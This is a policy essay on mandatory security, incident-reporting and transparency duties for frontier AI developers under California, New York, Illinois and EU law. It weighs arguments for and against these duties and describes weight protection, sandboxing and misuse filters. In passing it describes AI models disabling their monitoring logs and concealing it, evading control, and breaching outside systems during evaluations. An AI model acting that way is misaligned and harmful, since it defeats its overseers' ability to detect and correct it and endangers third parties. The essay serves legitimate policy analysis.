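# Mandatory secure-deployment, incident-reporting and transparency duties for frontier AI: arguments and trade-offs

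## The duties, the developers they bind and the laws that impose them

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. Details vary, but the laws generally require a developer to secure its models, report serious incidents to a public authority, and disclose what it knows about a model's dangerous capabilities.

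A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. A company secures a model when, for example, it keeps unreleased weights on machines from which most of its own staff cannot copy files. It has an incident to report if a model at work inside the company disables the logs its engineers use to monitor it and conceals this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It meets a disclosure duty when, for example, it tests a new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon and publishes a summary of the tests and their results by the day of release.

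These laws leave much to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing its law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. In return, the state makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He also favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

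The American states therefore impose the security duty indirectly. California requires a large developer to publish a description of how it secures unreleased model weights and to follow it, but sets no standard of protection that the weights must meet. Illinois repeats the clause, and New York's version also covers the security of weights. A developer that commits to only weak protection has to provide no more than that, at least under this part of the law.

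### The terms, as California defines them

The vocabulary comes mostly from section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The other two states borrowed heavily from it. The definitions below come from the bill as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

A frontier model must first be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training used more than 10^26 operations, which are individual calculations on whole or decimal numbers. The count is cumulative, so if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward),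 the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

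- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a large enough harm and a listed kind of conduct. Summaries sometimes miss this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer from a Washington policy group, lists the casualty threshold and the kinds of conduct side by side as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that gives bad dosage advice to thousands of patients and injures 200 of them one at a time poses no catastrophic risk, because there is no single incident and careless medical advice is not on the list. An autonomous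 cyberattack that could cause $900 million in damage and hurt nobody also falls outside the definition, because the harm is too small.

The California Legislature also made three exclusions from its definition of catastrophic risk. The first covers risks from information a model provides that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes military use. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. A separate clause excludes falls in share value from the billion-dollar damage threshold.

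A safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute, is the set of documented technical and organisational protocols a developer uses to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, the measures the developer takes when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights and its handling of incidents.

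Another of the ten is risk from "internal use", a term that SB 53 uses repeatedly but never defines. Readers have to infer its meaning from the contrast with "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Internal use is then the developer's own use of the model, such as having it write code or run experiments. This may happen well before release, in a period that a law applying only from the point of sale would miss. The developer's framework has to address the possibility that a model used in this way will circumvent oversight.

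Giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment either. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a testing firm without first publishing a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds "researching" to the exempt purposes, which could matter to people who study models for security flaws.

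### Which developers the laws cover

California defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold. Because intent is enough, the law applies while training is still under way. The definition seems to exclude a start-up that lightly adjusts somebody else's frontier model, since the start-up has itself used far less computing power. A compliance guide to the New York law in the National Law Review (2026) is more cautious and advises firms that fine-tune or materially modify models to check closely whether that law covers them.

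A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a large technology group therefore counts as large.

In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who work on these risks for raising concerns. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

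Only large developers must disclose what they found when they tested a model for dangerous abilities, which is the disclosure people usually have in mind. A smaller frontier developer's report has to include little more than details like the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

The tiers differ even more in enforcement, because California's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and conceals a critical safety incident has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek that penalty from it, though other laws might reach the conduct. Illinois's penalty clause has the same limit, and the National Law Review describes New York's similarly. This may explain why accounts of the New York law disagree. The Paypers (2026), a payments-industry news site, presents it as a law for large developers,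 while the National Law Review's guide says that transparency and incident-reporting duties fall on frontier developers generally. The guide follows the law's structure more closely, but the news report is roughly right about which developers risk a penalty.

Computing power and revenue do not measure danger, but the review criteria in SB 53 partly explain their use. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since the developer has the best records of its own training runs. A developer who obtains the same abilities from less computing power is not covered. The legislature recognised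 this weakness, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, whereas earlier drafts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, would have let the Attorney General alter them by regulation.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a model with systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European rules but none of the three state laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. There is no revenue test. Article 55 requires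 developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for both the models and their physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty applies regardless of what the developer has promised.

### How the laws arrived

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis but are compatible. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the veto statement, in which Newsom called for regulation based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and to the expert working group he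 then set up.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much slimmer bill that drew on the working group's report. It dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down fully before they began to train it. It also dropped the annual outside audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the fines tied to the cost of computing. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

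The European duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market on that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information from these developers and fine them.

Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law. The bill before Governor Kathy Hochul in late 2025 covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power and forbade them to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses California's 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services administers it and expects large developers to register by that date.

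The latest of these laws is Illinois's SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Other states have now enacted two of the provisions that California dropped: the audit in Illinois, and the 72-hour deadline in both Illinois and New York. Shutdown powers may follow, as they are among California's proposals of November 2026, but Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are recommendations and not yet law.

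*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, treats the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set that pulls American regulation towards the EU's model. The first half of that claim is well supported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of California and New York, and the thresholds match exactly. The resemblance to the EU's model is weaker, because the EU has a lower threshold and a direct security duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a more modest claim, describing an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks.

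Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to *United States*, a survey of the American rules by the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam. He reports that the federal administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that proposals in Congress for mandatory rules have not yet become law.

In Illinois, transparency and incident reporting seem to begin when the Act takes effect, a year before the safety framework and audits are required on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly attached the 2028 date only to the framework and audits, and set no separate date for the reports. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed, gives the 2028 date for transparency reporting. Transparency reports may be thin at first, because large developers have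 to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have.

The state security duties in the table are those that operate through the safety framework. The European disclosure duty requires developers to give information mainly to the regulator and much less to the public.

| Jurisdiction | Securing models | Reporting incidents | Disclosing dangerous capabilities |
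|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Yes, from 2 August 2025 | Yes, from 2 August 2025 | Yes, from 2 August 2025 |
| California (SB 53) | Yes, from 1 January 2026 | Yes, from 1 January 2026 | Yes, from 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
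| United States (federal) | No | No | No |

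## Why make the duties binding, and why wait

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks more than two years before any American state required them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, those company documents later served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The case for binding law therefore has to explain what a legal duty adds to something that companies were already doing. It rests on four premises:

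1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. People outside the company would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.
3. Competition penalises a developer that takes more care than its rivals.
4. A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise.

If all four of these claims hold, companies will tend to spend less on safety than the public would want, and outsiders will struggle to notice. Each claim is at least partly true, but they are not equally strong and do not all support the same kind of law.

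### What developers know

A developer tests its unreleased models, keeps the logs of what they did inside the company and knows how well it protects their weights. Outsiders see very little of this without the developer's help. The working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 emphasized this problem. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the companies did to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models in use.

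A low score does not show that a company is hiding anything bad, so the working group also looked at past cases in other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

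That caveat matters because AI companies have often published the alarming results themselves. Much of the working group's evidence that biological risks had grown came from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. In one from April 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Some companies have since gone further. Anthropic (2026) promised in February to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and says its published safety goals are much more detailed than existing laws require.

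This is a good reply to the claim that companies disclose nothing unless forced, but a weaker argument against a law. A company that publishes voluntarily chooses what to include, and readers of its system card cannot tell which tests the company ran but left out. A legal duty sets a minimum and also covers companies that would rather disclose nothing.

A larger problem is that developers may not know enough about the risks themselves, even if they know more than anyone else. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. However, the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A disclosure law would inform the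 government of this uncertainty but would not resolve it.

### Who bears the harm

Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but that would not protect them from an epidemic that a model helped to start. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI in this respect with seat belts and tobacco, where people can greatly reduce their own risk through their choices. Economists call costs that fall on people outside a transaction "externalities", and a company that does not pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it.

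Companies do pay for some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits and lost customers. Under a 1998 settlement, the four largest American tobacco companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. But the settlement came more than forty years after researchers found strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. A developer might also be unable to pay. California's billion-dollar damage threshold is twice the revenue at which a frontier developer counts as large. A company just above the revenue threshold could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and the victims or the state would bear the rest. This worry is weaker for a company as rich as Google, although compensation can't undo deaths.

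The premise also assumes that the harm is a real possibility. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence of harm as well established for scams and biased outputs, and as unclear but growing for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control over models. This division follows the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

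The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger. By November 2026, Scott Singer and colleagues could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without authorisation, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify*. Those incidents make the externality argument more persuasive for cyberattacks, because the victims had no part in deciding to run the models. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons.

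### What competition does to a careful developer

Suppose two developers would each need three months to secure a new model properly. If only one takes the time, its rival gains three months of sales. Each therefore has a reason to skip the delay, even if both would prefer that both accept it. A law that binds both developers removes that reason, because neither falls behind the other when both take the time.

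Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, applies this reasoning to the company itself. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to carry on. Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

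Anthropic's own experience is rather encouraging. In May 2025 it activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so without waiting for anyone else, and at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, which suggests that a careful developer can sometimes prompt its rivals to follow.

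This may not last as the necessary safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. No company can reach that level of security through conscientiousness alone. The argument from competition is strongest for security this demanding, but a law that only requires companies to describe their security would not produce it either.

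Governments worry about competition too. In May 2026, President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of a federal order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a version that made the review voluntary.

He has a point, since an American law does little to constrain developers outside its jurisdiction. How much this matters depends on how much a duty slows developers down. A ban on releasing a model until the developer has shown it to be safe might delay release by months, whereas summarising tests the company has already run takes far less time. A duty to secure model weights probably helps preserve a national lead, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it.

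### Promises that a company can withdraw

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of capability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this general promise to pause.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that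 people who worry about races have in mind. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements planned for more capable models. It could have kept the old structure and made those requirements loose enough to meet easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

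That last conclusion goes too far, because the old policy did make Anthropic build better safeguards. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, the company had to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. But a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would be a real sacrifice, and Anthropic revised its promise before its models reached the levels where it expected safeguards to be hardest to provide.

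Anthropic had made a smaller revision in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. Anthropic revised the policy three more times between April and May 2026, according to its list of versions.

California's law would almost certainly not have stopped any of this. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of its RSP on the day the policy took effect. It also meets its statutory duties through separate documents, so it is unclear how much of the RSP the law covers. A company cannot opt out of the duty to have a framework and follow it, but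 to hold the company to a particular safeguard, legislators would have to write that safeguard, or a standard for it, into the statute.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

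On paper this is more than California requires, since SB 53 does not require companies to hire an auditor. But it is hard to hold anyone to it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

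The administration has at least tried to add deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. It is too early to know whether they will meet these deadlines, and a company that misses one faces no legal penalty.

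The public may not learn much about the separate federal reviews of new models either. Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) found in August that the White House did not intend to publish its framework for vetting models before release. Only companies that might take part would know the details.

Some companies that make voluntary promises do not think those promises are enough. Anthropic supported SB 53, and it writes in its new RSP that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, perhaps through national regulation. A company is fairly credible when it says its own promises are too weak, although people may suspect that a large developer asking for rules wants to burden its competitors.

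### The evidence dilemma

Even someone who accepts all four premises might think it too soon to legislate. The International AI Safety Report calls this timing problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may make rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave them unprepared.

The main lesson Bommasani and colleagues draw from the early internet is that waiting makes security problems harder to fix. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program he had written to count the machines connected to the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had long warned about weak security. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to remove once businesses had built on top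 of them.

Examples like this need some caution, because anyone who looks back for ignored warnings will choose ones that proved right. A list of technologies whose dangers people exaggerated would make waiting look wise. The history shows that delay can be very harmful, but not how likely that is for AI.

The working group proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose the safety practices they have chosen and outside assessors check the claims. Whistleblowers and independent researchers reveal what the companies omit, and reports of harmful events show how the models behave in practice. Legislators can use this information to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The working group did not endorse any bill, but a July analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

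Requiring information first is attractive because mistakes do relatively little harm. Companies will have written some unnecessary reports if the danger turns out to be slight, but the government will have had some warning if it is grave. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is consistent with this approach, since he agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

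Information does not prevent a catastrophe, however. If capabilities jump suddenly, officials may learn of the danger only shortly before everybody else does. The reports may also have no effect unless somebody decides which findings would justify stricter rules. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. It now plans to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases. Singer and colleagues likewise call SB 53 a first step and say it should not be the last.

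### The case against acting now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument against treating AI as an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They warn that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligent machine would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

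Slow adoption offers some protection against harms that depend on widespread use, but little against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened in several of the 2026 breaches. In any case, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies mostly to measures like licensing. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, and duties to disclose test results and report incidents are a natural way to do that.

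A more specific worry is that law will lock in today's methods. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own policy, which the company could rewrite whenever it liked. Anthropic replaced several detailed testing rules in 2024 because new research could make such methods out of date, and by 2026 it considered fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Detailed rules in a statute would probably fare worse because they are harder to revise. John Bailey of AEI favours mandatory transparency over detailed rules for much the same reason.

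SB 53 largely avoids the problem by prescribing no particular tests or safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that California's building code fixes even the height of a stair, and people still build houses there. This is only a partial counterexample to the worry, because stairs change little from year to year.

Leaving the content open also strengthens the complaint that companies will produce paperwork instead of safety. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that the schedule pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Three months is also California's default interval for sending the state summaries of risks from internal use, although the law lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. A company can reduce duplication by including its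 transparency report in a system card it already planned to publish, but that does not guarantee that anybody learns something useful from the result.

Critics also fear capture, in which the companies a law is supposed to restrain shape it for their own benefit. They have grounds for concern, because the laws borrow from leading developers' frameworks and experts move between policy work and the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group and contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's later study, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the same study, is now at OpenAI. Both did the work before they moved, so this is a reason to check the arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

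The usual fear is that expensive rules will keep small competitors out. SB 53 seems poorly suited to that, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislative history gives more support to a different fear, that industry will weaken the rules. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, stopped requiring companies to publish assessments of risk from internal use, and spared medium-sized companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

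The last major objection is that existing law is enough. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should by default be free to experiment with new technologies, and that the law can deal with most problems if they arise. Trump made a cruder version of this argument on the day of the Accord, when he told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

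One advantage of liability over regulation is that a court can hold a company responsible for a harm without legislators having to know in advance which precaution would have prevented it. Bommasani and colleagues accept that courts and existing agencies would oversee AI even without a new law, but they object that litigation is reactive and piecemeal, as it was after the Morris worm.

Liability also depends on information. Someone harmed by a model may need to show what the developer knew about the danger and how it responded, which can take years to establish without disclosure. A duty to publish safety practices would help such a claimant and could also help a careful developer defend itself, so disclosure and liability are better seen as complements. A lawsuit also cannot do much about a catastrophe whose damages exceed the defendant's assets.

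### Objections to any duty and objections to a design

Some of these criticisms would apply even to a law that only required a developer to send the government a one-page notice after a model escaped its control. Thierer's general position would still weigh against such a law, since he wants the state to rely on existing remedies unless it can show a compelling need, and so would Trump's stated preference for self-policing. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, may hold a similar view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called the June order on federal model reviews a step in the right direction, but applauded the White House for describing the process as voluntary. To answer these critics, a supporter of the law has to show that voluntary disclosure and lawsuits leave a serious gap.

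The imaginary law is too small to cause most of the worries about rigid methods, wasted paperwork and burdens on small companies. Those are objections to a law's design, which legislators can change. Trade groups in California divided roughly along these lines. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it, which implies that they would have tolerated some version.

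The argument that the evidence is still too thin is a strong objection to setting a technical standard that may soon be wrong, but a weak objection to collecting the missing evidence.

Answering one objection to a law's design can make another worse. A law that lets each developer choose its own safeguards does not lock in today's methods, but a company can comply by making weak promises and keeping them. Naming the safeguards in the law prevents this, but the list may be out of date within a few years. Legislators face this choice most directly when they decide how developers must secure their models.

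## Secure deployment: what the law can require

To deploy a model securely, a developer must protect the weights from theft, contain the model while its own staff use and test it, limit misuse by customers after release, and be able to withdraw or stop the model if something goes wrong. A failure in one of these can undo the others. For example, someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

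### Protecting the weights

Stealing a model can be far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of this kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief with the weights could misuse it at little cost.

Developers protect weights by keeping few copies, encrypting them, and limiting the people and programs that can read them. They can also limit how fast data leaves the hardware, which slows theft because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, which gives the security team some chance of noticing. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective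 and very disruptive.

Much of the burden of securing model weights is lost productivity, because researchers want to experiment with the weights that the security team wants to lock away. Some experts said that no more than a few dozen people should have access. Others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. A developer can ease the conflict by building restricted interfaces that let researchers work with a model but make it hard to copy.

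Thieves look for the weakest point in a company's security. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, and warns that heavy spending against one kind does not make up for neglecting another. A company with excellent encryption could still lose a model because an engineer kept a spare copy on a laptop. Some researchers' laptops still hold model weights, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

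Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can reveal some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. But a rival who learns a technique still has to pay to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

### Containing the model during internal use and testing

A model may also damage the developer's systems, or other people's, from the inside. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies under the AI Act, treats models, like employees, as possible insider threats. It calls for sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit the files, programs and networks a model can reach.

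Isolation makes a model less useful. A coding agent without internet access cannot download a software library it needs, and work slows down if a person has to approve each of its actions. Testing creates another difficulty, because the least restrained version of a model may be the one in the test environment, perhaps attacking practice targets. Evaluators need to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, so the Chapter tells developers to give them access to the version with the fewest safety measures.

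One wrong network setting can defeat a sandbox. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is strong evidence that containment can fail without anyone noticing. A rule that covers only the sandbox would not fix this, because the developer also needs logs, alarms and somebody who reads them to detect a failure.

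### Limiting misuse and stopping a model after release

Once customers can use a model, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what people ask and what the model answers, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. The developer can also check customers' identities and reserve some abilities for people it has vetted, such as security researchers who need a model's full cyber capabilities.

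Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. Each day, it would let through 10 dangerous requests and block about 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous requests but block more legitimate work. A vaccine researcher's questions about a virus, for example, can resemble those of someone who wants to spread it. The Safety and Security Chapter acknowledges that blocking only the dangerous material takes more technical effort than a blunter approach.

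People who want to misuse a model can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a developer has to notice repeated attempts and close accounts as well as filter single requests. To do this, it has to keep and inspect some of its customers' conversations, which reduces their privacy. Identity checks also fail if an attacker takes over a vetted customer's account.

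Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters of this kind, as reasonable. This is some evidence that such filters are practical, although a company is not a neutral judge of its own spending. It is harder to predict how long a safeguard will remain effective, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. The experts RAND consulted recognised significant uncertainty about how well many AI-specific protections work, and RAND expected its recommendations on them to change rapidly. The Chapter addresses this uncertainty by requiring developers to test their safeguards against people trying to defeat them and to consider the probability that a safeguard's effectiveness will change.

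If the safeguards fail, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, return customers to an older version or end a training run. Maintaining this ability is probably much less burdensome than using it, particularly if hospitals or banks have come to rely on the model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of California's vetoed bill, contains a clause that would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown.

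Withdrawing a model fails when someone else controls a copy, such as a thief or a customer who runs it on their own machines. It also fails if the developer waits too long, which is one argument for letting the state order a shutdown.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a model "secure" means little without naming the attacker, so RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kinds of attack on the weights that a system could probably defeat. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

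| Level | Attacks the system should defeat | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals | Weights on servers only; outside security reviews |
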